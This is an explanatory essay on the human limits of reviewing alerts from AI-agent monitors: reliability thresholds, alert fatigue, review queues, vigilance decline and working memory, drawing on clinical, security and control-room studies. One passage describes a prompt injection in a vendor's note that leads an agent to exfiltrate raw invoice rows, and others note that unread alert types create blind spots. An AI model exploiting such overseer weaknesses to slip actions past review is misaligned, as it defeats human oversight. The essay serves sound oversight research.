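Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an alerting system must be to help its user. They collected 35 results from 20 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people doing the same task unaided, and fitted a line relating the benefit of the aid to its reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, below which people did better on average without the aid.

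The figure has become a popular but rough rule of thumb. Schuler reports that reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the results, so more than half came from other differences between the studies or from chance. An aid with a reliability of 0.65 could easily help in one job while one with a reliability of 0.75 did harm in another. The kind of error matters too. In experiments by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), student pilots did better with a system that made four false alarms for every event it missed than with one that made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. This result is hard to reconcile with the harm that Dixon and colleagues found from false alarms.

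The 0.70 figure refers to reliability, the share of all the system's judgements that are correct, including decisions not to alert. It is easily mistaken for the share of alerts that are true. In the running example, the monitor makes 197 errors in 100,000 actions (196 false alarms and one missed harmful action), so its reliability is 99.8%, but only 2% of its alerts are true. When harmful actions are rare, a monitor can easily exceed 0.70 even though almost all its alerts are false. The two measures are closer in laboratory studies, which make dangerous events much more common than they are at work.

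She also can't realistically work without the monitor. People in the laboratory could do the whole task by hand, but she would have about a fifth of a second for each action if she had to review 100,000 in six hours. She has time to read 120. If she chose them at random, she would find a harmful one about every 167 days. If she reads 120 of the monitor's alerts, she finds 2.4 a day. Even with 98% false alarms, an action the monitor flags is 400 times as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random.

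Schuler also found a threshold near 70%, but his is for the share of alarms that are true. People mostly followed alarms without checking them above this threshold and mostly checked them below it. He takes the similarity to Wickens and Dixon's figure as a sign that people check when they should. But the two figures measure different things, and his data on checking came from only three publications, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

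### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, too short to show what happens over months. Hospital records cover longer periods. Doctors call the loss of response "alert fatigue", a term that covers several possible causes. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two of them.

The first hypothesis was that overload would lead clinicians to accept fewer alerts, because they had too much to process or too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The second was that clinicians would become desensitised, or habituated, responding well to a new alert at first and then less and less as they kept seeing it.

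The records covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) between January 2010 and June 2013. Over 430,803 visits by about 100,000 patients, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions or allergies. The researchers calculated the share of alerts each clinician accepted and compared it with several measures of workload. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug warnings.

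| What varied | Acceptance of reminders | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or visits per year | No detectable difference | Against overload from the amount of work |
| Reminders per visit | 30% lower for each extra reminder | For overload |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 10% lower for each extra 5 percentage points | For overload, though it also fits distrust |
| Number of illnesses per patient | Lower for sicker patients, but not reliably after adjustment | Weakly for overload |
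| Months since a new reminder appeared | An early peak and then a fall for one reminder in six | Against desensitisation |

These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. The 95% confidence intervals were 18% to 40% for an extra reminder and 5% to 14% for the repeats. Drug warnings showed a similar pattern for repeats, but clinicians accepted so few of these warnings that the rate had little room to fall.

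Ancker and colleagues found no effect of yearly patient numbers, but this is weaker evidence against overload than it looks. A clinician who works five days a week sees more patients than one who works two, without being more rushed with each. The study did not measure time pressure or interruptions, where one would expect overload to appear.

Their test of desensitisation was also small, with enough data for only six new reminders, from 46 clinicians. Acceptance fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and the researchers suspect that by late in the season many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become desensitised to reminders in general before the new ones were introduced. But an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that doctors' response rate to alerts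 about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond to a monitor's alarm if they had recently heard more alarms that required no action. Distrust, habituation, or a busy shift could explain the delay.

Ancker and colleagues' main results don't show whether clinicians responded any worse to the reminders that mattered. A typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she received one more that was useless, rightly dismissed it, and treated the others as before, her acceptance rate would fall by 24% (3.2/4.2 = 0.76), which is well within the interval around the measured 30% fall. Likewise, if clinicians never accepted repeats but treated first-time reminders as before, raising the share of repeats by 5 percentage points would lower acceptance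 by about 7%, which is within the interval around the measured 10% fall. Clinicians did accept some repeats, so the true effect of adding repeats in this way is smaller, but the data don't rule out that it accounts for most of the fall.

Sending an alert twice provides much less protection than two independent readings would, because people tend to dismiss what they dismissed before. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders that they had overridden the first time, compared with 51.9% of those they had first accepted. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Much of this is consistency, since a good reason for dismissing an alert usually still holds months later. But suppose an overseer wrongly dismisses 49% of actionable alerts. With two independent readings, 24% would be dismissed both times. If she instead dismisses 88% of repeats of alerts she has already dismissed,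 43% would be.

### When ignoring an alert is the right response

Everything described so far might be sensible behaviour. If a type of alert is nearly always wrong, someone without time to read everything should skip it and read something else.

Drug allergy warnings are the best-documented possible example of desensitisation. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviews 69 publications on them. In the largest override study it describes, doctors at a teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices overrode 81% of 158,023 warnings over three years. At two other medical centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Desensitisation could explain that rise, but the review also points to defects in the warnings. Many systems warn about a whole class of drugs when the patient reacted to one of them, and allergy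 lists often include mild side effects that are not allergies. Doctors commonly explained an override by saying that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after doctors overrode such warnings, and harm was infrequent. That single study gives some support to the doctors' decisions. A high override rate, like a high approval rate, can come from correct decisions, although Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, consider alerts almost futile when override rates exceed 90%.

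Security analysts' work is closer to overseeing AI agents, since both involve reading machine-generated reports of suspicious activity on computers. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's networks for attacks, and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them."

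In the interviews, "false positive" covered two kinds of alarm. Some were mistaken. Many more, in the analysts' view, were what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected what it was written to detect but the activity was legitimate. For instance, one rule flags outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run because their older software needs them. Once an analyst has confirmed that a company does this, further alarms add no information, and ignoring them is reasonable until the company's policy changes.

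In another of their examples, a customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would trigger the same one. It is sensible to dismiss each alarm after a glance at the order, but an analyst who dismissed them all by title would miss a real attack. Similarly, an overseer who learns that alerts about deleted files are always an agent cleaning up after itself would miss a harmful deletion.

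Alahmadi and colleagues recorded what analysts believed about their alarms but didn't check the analysts' decisions against known answers, so the study can't show that ignoring alarms did no harm. Their paper opens with a case where it did. In 2013, a detection tool at the retailer Target flagged the malicious software that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism towards the tool may have played a part.

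In a small later study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a genuine problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their answers correctly. Their accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many real problems they missed. If 83% of the alarms had been harmless, someone who dismissed every one would have scored the same. The weak justifications are concerning because an analyst who dismisses a familiar type of alarm without knowing why it is harmless may not notice when that reason stops applying.

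About 0.01% of daily security alerts at one large site were linked to true attacks, according to measurements cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, an overseer with 200 alerts a day would see about one such alert every 50 days. Ndichu and colleagues say that analysts cope by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity, or trusting the tool's own severity score, and warn that this creates blind spots a skilled attacker can exploit. Ignoring alerts that would be safe to skip if harm were random can become dangerous if an attacker knows which ones go unread.

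### Telling sensible neglect from harmful neglect

Suppose 120 of the overseer's 200 daily alerts are of a poor type that contains 1 actionable alert a day, and the other 80 are of a better type that contains 3. She has time to read 120. If she reads them in random order, she reads 2.4 of the 4 actionable alerts on average. If she reads all 80 of the better type and 40 of the poor type, she averages 3.3. Neglecting the poor type is therefore the best use of her time, as long as all the actionable alerts matter equally. If the actionable alert of the poor type would prevent ten times as much harm as each of the others, she should read the poor type first.

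Even when the overseer chooses well which alerts to read, two actionable ones go unread every three days. Ignoring some alerts can therefore be sensible for her but harmful for the organisation. Blaming her would not help, but the organisation could give her more time or fix the rule that produces the poor alerts.

Someone else has to judge a sample of the alerts she dismissed, separately for each type and without knowing her verdict, to find out which types she can safely ignore. If none of 360 randomly chosen alerts of one type is actionable, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 120 are. Reading 360 alerts at three minutes each would take 18 hours, and the result would only just rule out the rate assumed here for the poor type. Showing that it is safe to ignore alerts from a rule that could catch something catastrophic would take a far larger sample, or an argument based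 on how the rule works.

A sample of this kind doesn't show whether the poor alerts also make her worse at handling the good ones. Testing that requires comparing her response to the same good alerts when there are more and fewer poor ones around them. The overall override rate isn't enough, because it also depends on the mix of alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant warnings. If half of all the warnings had been irrelevant and the pharmacists had overridden every one of those, removing them would have produced exactly that fall with no change in how anyone treated the rest.

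The most direct evidence of harmful neglect that Ancker and colleagues cite is a review of patient records by Miller and colleagues (2011). Experts judged whether staff had been right to override interaction warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with a wrong override was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. Patients who set off many alerts at once may also be harder to treat, so the other alerts may not be the whole cause. But the experts judged each override on its merits, so a larger number of justified dismissals can't explain this result, though it could explain the results of the studies that counted only clicks.

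## How fast alerts can arrive and how long a person can review them

At 3 minutes each, the overseer can carefully read only 120 of her 200 alerts in her six hours. Either she leaves 80 unread, including on average 1.6 of the 4 actionable ones, or she spends less than 3 minutes on each. Saving the other 80 for the next day doesn't help, because another 200 arrive then. By the end of a five-day week she would be 400 alerts behind, which is more than three days' work.

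### Why queues form before her day is full

A reviewer could just keep up with 120 alerts a day if they arrived exactly three minutes apart and each took exactly three minutes to read. In practice, several arrive together and then none for a while. She can't use the quiet minutes to read alerts that haven't arrived, so she loses that time, and alerts in the next cluster have to wait.

If ten alerts arrive at once, the reviewer needs 30 minutes to read them. At 60 alerts a day, new arrivals take up half of her time, so she needs an hour to clear that backlog. At 100 a day, new arrivals take up five sixths of her time, and clearing the same backlog takes three hours.

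Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for one person serving one queue:

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average reading time and ρ is the share of her time that the alerts take up. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at random moments, and that many are quick to read while a few take much longer. At 100 alerts a day, ρ is 100 × 3 / 360, or 0.83, and the average alert waits 15 minutes before she opens it. About one in six waits more than half an hour.

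| Alerts in six hours | Share of her time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 90 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 15 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 33 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 69 minutes |
| 120 or more | 100% or more | keeps growing |

These are long-run averages, and a six-hour day that starts with an empty queue is too short for the longest waits to build up fully. The waits would also be half as long if every reading took exactly three minutes. But the formula ignores bursts with a common cause, such as a faulty tool that makes fifty agents trip the same rule, which would lengthen the waits.

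A half-hour wait does no harm if the alert describes something that happened yesterday. If an agent has to stop until the reviewer approves a command, the company loses half an hour of the agent's work. If the agent keeps running, the reviewer may open the alert after its deadline, and it then counts as a miss even if she judges it correctly.

### Reading faster

She could spend 1.8 minutes on each of the 200 alerts. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy she would lose. If every minute of reading adds the same amount of independent evidence, sensitivity (d') grows with the square root of reading time, so hers would fall from 2 to about 1.55. With half the ideal criterion shift, she would misjudge 69% of the actionable alerts instead of 49%. She would catch about 1.3 a day, only slightly more than the 1.2 she would catch by reading 120 alerts carefully and ignoring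 the rest.

Reading faster works less well if part of each reading yields no evidence. The reviewer may need the first minute to open the log and work out what the agent was supposed to be doing. Cutting the reading from 3 minutes to 1.8 would then cut the useful part from 2 minutes to 0.8, and she would catch only about 0.7 a day. A looser criterion for acting would favour reading everything quickly, but it would also lead to many more needless actions.

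Combining quick looks with careful readings may work better than either alone. If she looks at every alert for 30 seconds, she uses 100 minutes and has time left for 86 careful readings. The square-root rule gives her a d' of about 0.8 for a 30-second look. If she chose the 86 alerts that looked most suspicious, she would carefully read about 2.9 of the 4 actionable ones, compared with 2.4 if she had skipped the quick looks and read 120 alerts at random. But if a quick look gives her no evidence, she would carefully read only 1.7.

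The square-root rule is a convenient assumption here. With real logs, reading longer probably stops helping after a few minutes, because by then she has seen everything in the log that could settle the question.

### The loads that doctors and security teams report

The running example's three minutes is close to what some doctors describe. For *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011) held focus groups with 44 staff at two US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres. One primary care clinician reported 60 to 70 alerts a day at two to three minutes each. That is 2 to 3.5 hours a day on top of seeing patients, and the clinic set aside no time for it. Another had counted 150 alerts on "a fairly regular day", which would take 5 to 7.5 hours at the same pace.

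These figures are one person's estimate and another's count for a single day, so they don't show what a typical load is. The researchers had also picked primary care staff who had lost track of unusually many or unusually few alerts. The accounts suggest that much of the load was avoidable. One clinician thought the workload would halve if other departments dealt with their own alerts, and another had just discovered, after eight years, that the software could sort alerts by patient.

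The figures for security teams are much larger and harder to trust. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Vectra sells software for detecting attacks, so it benefits if buyers believe they are overwhelmed. The average is also per team, so the load per person can't be calculated without the teams' sizes. Dealing with the remaining third would take about twelve people with six hours each if an alert took three minutes, but fewer than two people if it took 20 seconds. Ndichu and colleagues also rely on industry reports for the number of alerts security teams face, so such numbers in a research paper were not necessarily measured by researchers.

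### Alarm limits in control rooms

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have gone further than doctors or security teams by publishing limits. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a trade body, issued EEMUA 191, a guide that rates how many new alarms one operator can handle. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) lists the guide's ratings for normal operation and adds its own label for the band between 2 and 5. The last column below converts the rates to the overseer's six hours.

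| New alarms per ten minutes | Rating | In six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Under 36 |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | 36 to 72 |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | 72 to 180 |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | 180 to 360 |
| Over 10 | Very likely unacceptable | Over 360 |

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, uses similar values. According to Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, the standard treats about 150 alarms a day as likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. These totals cover 24 hours at a desk where several people work in turn, so they are not one person's daily capacity. Over six hours, they come to roughly 36 and 72 alarms.

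The overseer's 200 alerts would fall in the "likely over-demanding" band, but the comparison is rough because the two jobs differ. The limits leave an operator most of the time free to run the plant, while the overseer only reviews alerts. Hollifield also defines an alarm as something that requires the operator to act, whereas the overseer can dismiss 98% of her alerts after reading them.

The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that the limits rest largely on what the companies on the drafting committees had found practical. A survey by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which found about five alarms per ten minutes, also led to the EEMUA guide. Hollifield, a consultant on the ISA committee, justifies the figure of one alarm in ten minutes by noting that an operator must notice the alarm, find the cause, choose an action, carry it out and check that it worked.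 He adds that the number of alarms matters less than the kind. An operator can restart several stopped pumps in ten minutes, but may be able to handle only a few alarms an hour if each requires working out why a tank with three inlets and three outlets is too full.

For the minutes after something goes wrong, EEMUA considers up to 10 alarms in 10 minutes manageable and expects operators to stop using the alarm system if there are more than 100. The limit of 10 has some independent support. Reising and two colleagues coded videos of operators in simulator training and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds to handle. Earlier researchers on mental workload advised against occupying people for more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about one minute per alarm, or 10 alarms in 10 minutes.

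The same 80% ceiling would limit the overseer to 96 alerts a day. At that rate, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes.

Reising and Montgomery also collected alarm records from 37 operator desks. The desks averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third met the target of fewer than one, but 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. Operator desks in general probably did worse, since companies had data mostly for their better-run desks.

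Averages can conceal such bursts. Hollifield gives the example of a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, just under one per ten minutes, but included two floods totaling 252 alarms in 70 minutes. An operator who can handle ten alarms in ten minutes could not have handled 182 of them. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* adds that the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informational, and that the operators missed key information that could have prevented the explosion.

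### Testing operators at different rates

The Center for Operator Performance, an industry consortium, asked Louisiana State University to test the published limits. In the first experiment, students ran a simulated pipeline while between 1 and 20 alarms arrived in ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the students responded equally fast at 1, 2, 5 and 10 alarms, and significantly more slowly at 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, calls the drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms severe. Grouping the alarms by priority instead of by time made the students faster.

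Working operators coped with higher rates. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 of them for an hour at a time, at rates between 15 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing, they took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. A queue began to build up at the highest rate, as expected, since 30 alarms in ten minutes leave only 20 seconds for each. The operators kept up their speed on the important alarms by spending less time on the unimportant ones, which made up 80% of the total.

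The *Chemical Processing* article, by two people involved in the research, concludes that the published limits are conservative. That is fair for operators with nothing else to do, but the article also warns that a limit on alarms means little unless it specifies the operator's other work. The reported results mostly concern speed and don't show how well operators can pick out a few important alarms from many similar ones.

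*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, came closer to testing that. Its 45 volunteers classified each alarm message as one of four kinds of target or as "not a target", and compared pairs of rotated figures when they had time. A message arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of messages were targets. Detection was worse at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ reliably. The share of targets made no detectable difference.

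That result doesn't necessarily contradict the low-prevalence effect, because Stanton and colleagues measured sensitivity, and rarity mainly shifts the criterion. They also had only five volunteers in each combination of rate and share, so they could have missed a fairly large effect.

### The vigilance decrement

Research on continuous monitoring gives some reason to think that the overseer's last alert of the day is harder to judge than her first, though we have so far assumed that they are equally easy.

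During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals as their watch went on. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his test, in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

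The speed at which events arrive matters, as does the length of time a person spends reviewing them. In a 1964 experiment by Jerison and Pickett, people detected about 90% of signals when they had to inspect 5 events a minute, but only about 30% when they had to inspect 30. The number of signals stayed the same, so signals were one-sixth as large a share of events at the faster rate. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of speed from that of prevalence.

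In *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979), Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity falls when events come at more than about 24 a minute and people must compare each event with a standard they hold in memory, instead of with something in front of them. In other tasks, he attributed the decline in detections to a growing reluctance to respond. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* and found that the pattern was more complicated, and also depended on whether people were judging sensory features such as brightness or symbols such as digits.

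An overseer judges an agent's actions partly against rules she remembers, but she reads only one alert every three minutes, far below Parasuraman's threshold. If Parasuraman is right, hours of reviewing should make her more reluctant to act on alerts but not much worse at telling which ones need action.

### The dispute over the cause

Many researchers think that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. They point out that people rate monitoring as demanding and stressful, and that performance tends to decline more over time on harder tasks. Critics object that "resources" are hard to measure separately from the performance they are supposed to explain.

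Others blame boredom, which lets attention wander. This fits most people's experience of dull work, but on its own it suggests that performance should decline most on easy tasks, which is not the usual finding. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed a compromise in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*. They suggest that people have as much attention as before but gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it drifts to their own thoughts.

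Detection may also decline during a watch because people learn how rare signals are. In *Role of Pretest Expectancy in Vigilance Decrement*, Colquhoun and Baddeley (1964) gave people practice sessions with either many or few signals before a watch with few. Detection fell more steeply among those who had practised with many. They had apparently started with too loose a criterion for reporting a signal and tightened it as the expected signals failed to appear, so part of the decrement in laboratory studies may come from misleading practice.

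These explanations are difficult to tell apart because a wandering mind can look like a loss of sensitivity. An observer with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 1 detects 84% of signals and responds to 16% of non-signals. If her mind wanders a fifth of the time and she doesn't respond then, those rates fall to 67% and 13%. The usual formula would then give a d' of 1.6, even though she distinguishes signals from non-signals as well as before when she is paying attention.

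McCarley and Yamani (2021) addressed this problem in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* by varying how strong the signals were. Someone who misses even an obvious signal was probably not paying attention, so misses of strong signals give an estimate of lapses. Misses of weaker signals can then reveal changes in sensitivity and criterion. They found evidence of more lapses, lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. The dispute may therefore be partly about how much each contributes to the decline in a given task, and there is little reason to expect the same mix when people review alerts as when they watch a dial.

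### Alerts that stay on the screen

Mackworth's volunteers missed a signal for good if they looked away when the pointer jumped. An alert in a queue stays until the overseer deals with it, so if her mind wanders for ten minutes, she falls three alerts behind but can still read them all. She also works at her own pace and must answer every alert, whereas Mackworth's volunteers went minutes at a time without having to respond.

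The best evidence on self-paced work comes from breast screening. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who had read mammograms from more than a million women. As a session went on, the experts read faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. This is strong evidence that the decline in vigilance seen in laboratory studies does not necessarily occur in skilled readers who set their own pace. But the experts read mammograms in batches of a few dozen women, which is much less work than reviewing alerts for six hours.

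If overseers read at their own pace, a tired one can speed up without anyone noticing. Developers who approve a coding agent's commands block fewer of them as a long session goes on. Fatigue could explain this, but so could habituation or well-founded trust in the agent.

Some oversight does resemble Mackworth's test. A person who watches an agent's commands scroll past, with a few seconds to interrupt a dangerous one, has to catch brief, rare signals at a pace she doesn't control. The laboratory findings apply to her much more directly, and Parasuraman's account predicts a real loss of sensitivity if the commands come fast enough and she has to check them against rules held in memory.

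### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept detecting signals about as well as in their first half-hour. How people spend the break seems to matter. In *Rest Is Best* (2015), Helton and Russell interrupted a monitoring task with either a rest or another task, and rest restored performance most.

Airports rotate their screeners for similar reasons. European Union rules say that screeners should normally examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then do something else for at least 10. Screeners have to keep up with the belt, so this limit is a poor guide to how long someone can work through a queue of alerts at her own pace.

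Breaks also reduce the overseer's reading time. If she rested for ten minutes of each of her six hours, she would read 100 alerts a day instead of 120, and on average 2 of them would be actionable instead of 2.4. To catch as many actionable alerts as before, she would have to judge 61% of them correctly instead of 51%. Mackworth's rests preserved an advantage of about that size, but they took up half of the time, and his volunteers were watching a dial rather than reading alerts.

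Rotation avoids that loss if a second person reviews alerts while the first rests, but the organisation then has to pay two people. The second reviewer also doesn't know what the first has just seen, which matters when an alert makes sense only alongside one from an hour earlier.

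## What overseers remember of the alerts they have seen

An overseer may not remember an alert from an hour ago, even if she has worked alone all day. She has to keep the details of one alert in mind while she judges it, recall earlier alerts that bear on it, and remember to do any tasks she has put off. The well-known limit on working memory applies mainly to the first of these.

### How complicated one alert can be

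In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can keep about seven items in mind. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed the later evidence and put the average at three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of ideas with strong links to one another in long-term memory and much weaker links to whatever else the person has in mind. For example, someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters "fbicbsibmirs" can remember them as four chunks instead of twelve separate letters.

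*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert of about this size. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are unremarkable. A reviewer has to connect the user's restriction, the raw rows, the file and the recipient to see the problem. Someone who has seen the trick before may be able to hold all four in memory as one chunk.

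Four is an average from tests that stop people from rehearsing or grouping the items, and other tests give different results. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair. Cowan lists seven rival views, including that elapsed time sets the limit and that each kind of material has its own limit.

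Cowan also excludes tests in which the material stays visible, because people can refresh their memory by looking again, as the overseer can with an alert on her screen.

Looking again doesn't always help. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested people on graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, a drug may work better in older patients, and that difference may be larger in women than in men. The problems were hard to split into smaller steps because people had to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell from three variables to four, and with five variables, people did no better than chance. The graphs displayed the information, so people probably struggled more to relate the variables to one another than to remember them.

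An overseer may therefore be unable to judge an alert whose danger depends on five facts at once, even if it is the only one she receives that day. She may judge it easily if she can split it into separate questions, such as whether the file contains raw rows and whether it is leaving the company. She reads alerts one at a time, so 200 simple alerts don't require her to hold 200 chunks in mind at once.

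Conklin and colleagues overlook this when they cite the four-chunk limit and describe alert fatigue as a sign that working memory has collapsed. Their paper proposes a design and has no data on reviewers' memory. Their inference would hold for an operator who must keep several unresolved alerts in mind at once, such as one who is repeatedly interrupted by new ones. Their warning that an overloaded operator may fail to connect a slow sequence of medium-severity alerts from different parts of a network is more plausible, because she has to remember alerts she has already closed to make that connection.

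### Whether more alerts make each one harder to remember

Suppose an overseer sees an alert at nine o'clock about an agent opening raw invoices, then receives the request to send report.csv at two. She might recognise something in the request, or she might have to recall the earlier alert with little to prompt her. Other memories can make either harder, an effect psychologists call interference.

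Theories of memory differ on which other memories interfere most. In one theory, the interference comes from other items on the same list, so each of today's 200 alerts makes the others harder to remember. This theory predicts a list-length effect, meaning that people remember an item less well when they studied it as part of a longer list. In another theory, the interference comes from earlier encounters with the same item, so the length of the list should have no effect. For example, an overseer who has seen a file called report.csv many times this month may not be able to tell whether she saw it this morning.

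Edward Strong reported the effect in 1912, and many later experiments found it too. But Dennis and Humphreys argued in 2001 that flaws in the experiments could have produced it. When the list is long, people usually wait longer between studying an item and being tested on it. They may also get bored during a long list, or use the spare time after a short one to rehearse it. And someone who has just finished a long list may not think back to how it began.

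Kinnell and Dennis (2011), in *The role of stimulus type in list length effects in recognition memory*, tried to remove all four problems. In one experiment, 40 students studied a list of 24 word pairs and another of 96, rating how related the words were so that they kept paying attention. After eight minutes on a sliding puzzle, they were tested on pairs from the start of each list. List length had no detectable effect on recognition of word pairs or photographs of scenes, but people recognised faces and fractals (intricate abstract patterns) less well after a longer list. Kinnell and Dennis concluded that items on a list interfere with one another only if they are quite similar.

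Brandt, Zaiser and Schnuerch (2018), in *Homogeneity of Item Material Boosts the List Length Effect in Recognition Memory*, offer a reason. In the memory model they use, an item's familiarity is the sum of its similarities to everything in memory. A longer list doesn't change the average gap in familiarity between studied and new items, but it makes familiarity vary more, so the two are harder to tell apart. However, most of what is in memory comes from before the list, so a few dozen extra items add little variation unless they resemble one another.

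A simplified version with invented numbers gives a feel for the size of this. If each memory adds one unit of variance, then

variance of familiarity = N + M + N(N − 1)c

where N is the number of alerts seen today, M the number of older memories, and c the degree to which similar alerts push familiarity up or down together. Let M be 1,000. If the alerts are unrelated (c = 0), going from 50 alerts to 200 raises the variance from 1,050 to 1,200, and her sensitivity to whether she has seen an alert before falls by about 6%. If they are somewhat alike (c = 0.05), the variance rises from about 1,170 to 3,190, and her sensitivity falls by about 39%.

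Brandt and colleagues found a list-length effect for photographs of flowers and landscapes. They found it for varied photographs of scenes and faces only after image filters made the pictures look more alike, as the model predicts.

Failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none, especially when the effect is usually small. *The list-length effect does not discriminate between models of recognition memory* (Annis, Lenes and colleagues, 2015) challenged an earlier analysis by Dennis and others that had taken such results as support for the second theory. The largest test so far, *A systematic re-examination of the list-length effect in recognition memory* (Yim, Osth and Dennis, 2020), shares an author with the studies that found no effect. It tested 3,600 people on lists that differed in length, study time, delay and type of material, with 60 people in each of 60 conditions. Longer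 lists did make recognition worse, but in a model fitted to the data, more of the interference came from other sources, such as earlier encounters with the same items. A later version of the paper adds that a square-root curve described the effect best. If interference from the list grows that way, it is about 41% higher with 200 alerts than with 100.

Alerts from one monitor share a template and a vocabulary, so people probably remember them more as they remember faces than as they remember unrelated words. An overseer also sees the same commands and file names week after week, and this repetition may harm her memory of the alerts more than the length of any one day's queue does.

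Seeing other alerts is likely to interfere more with an overseer's ability to recall an alert than with her ability to recognise it. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* notes that several kinds of interference appear when people must recall something but often not when they only have to recognise it. A search box that brings up this morning's alerts about invoices would therefore help the overseer, because she would only have to recognise the right one. The amount of other material may matter less than whether there is any. In experiments by Unsworth and colleagues, described in *Specialized recall procedures*, people took longer to recall a list if they had studied another one since, but the length of the other list made no further difference.

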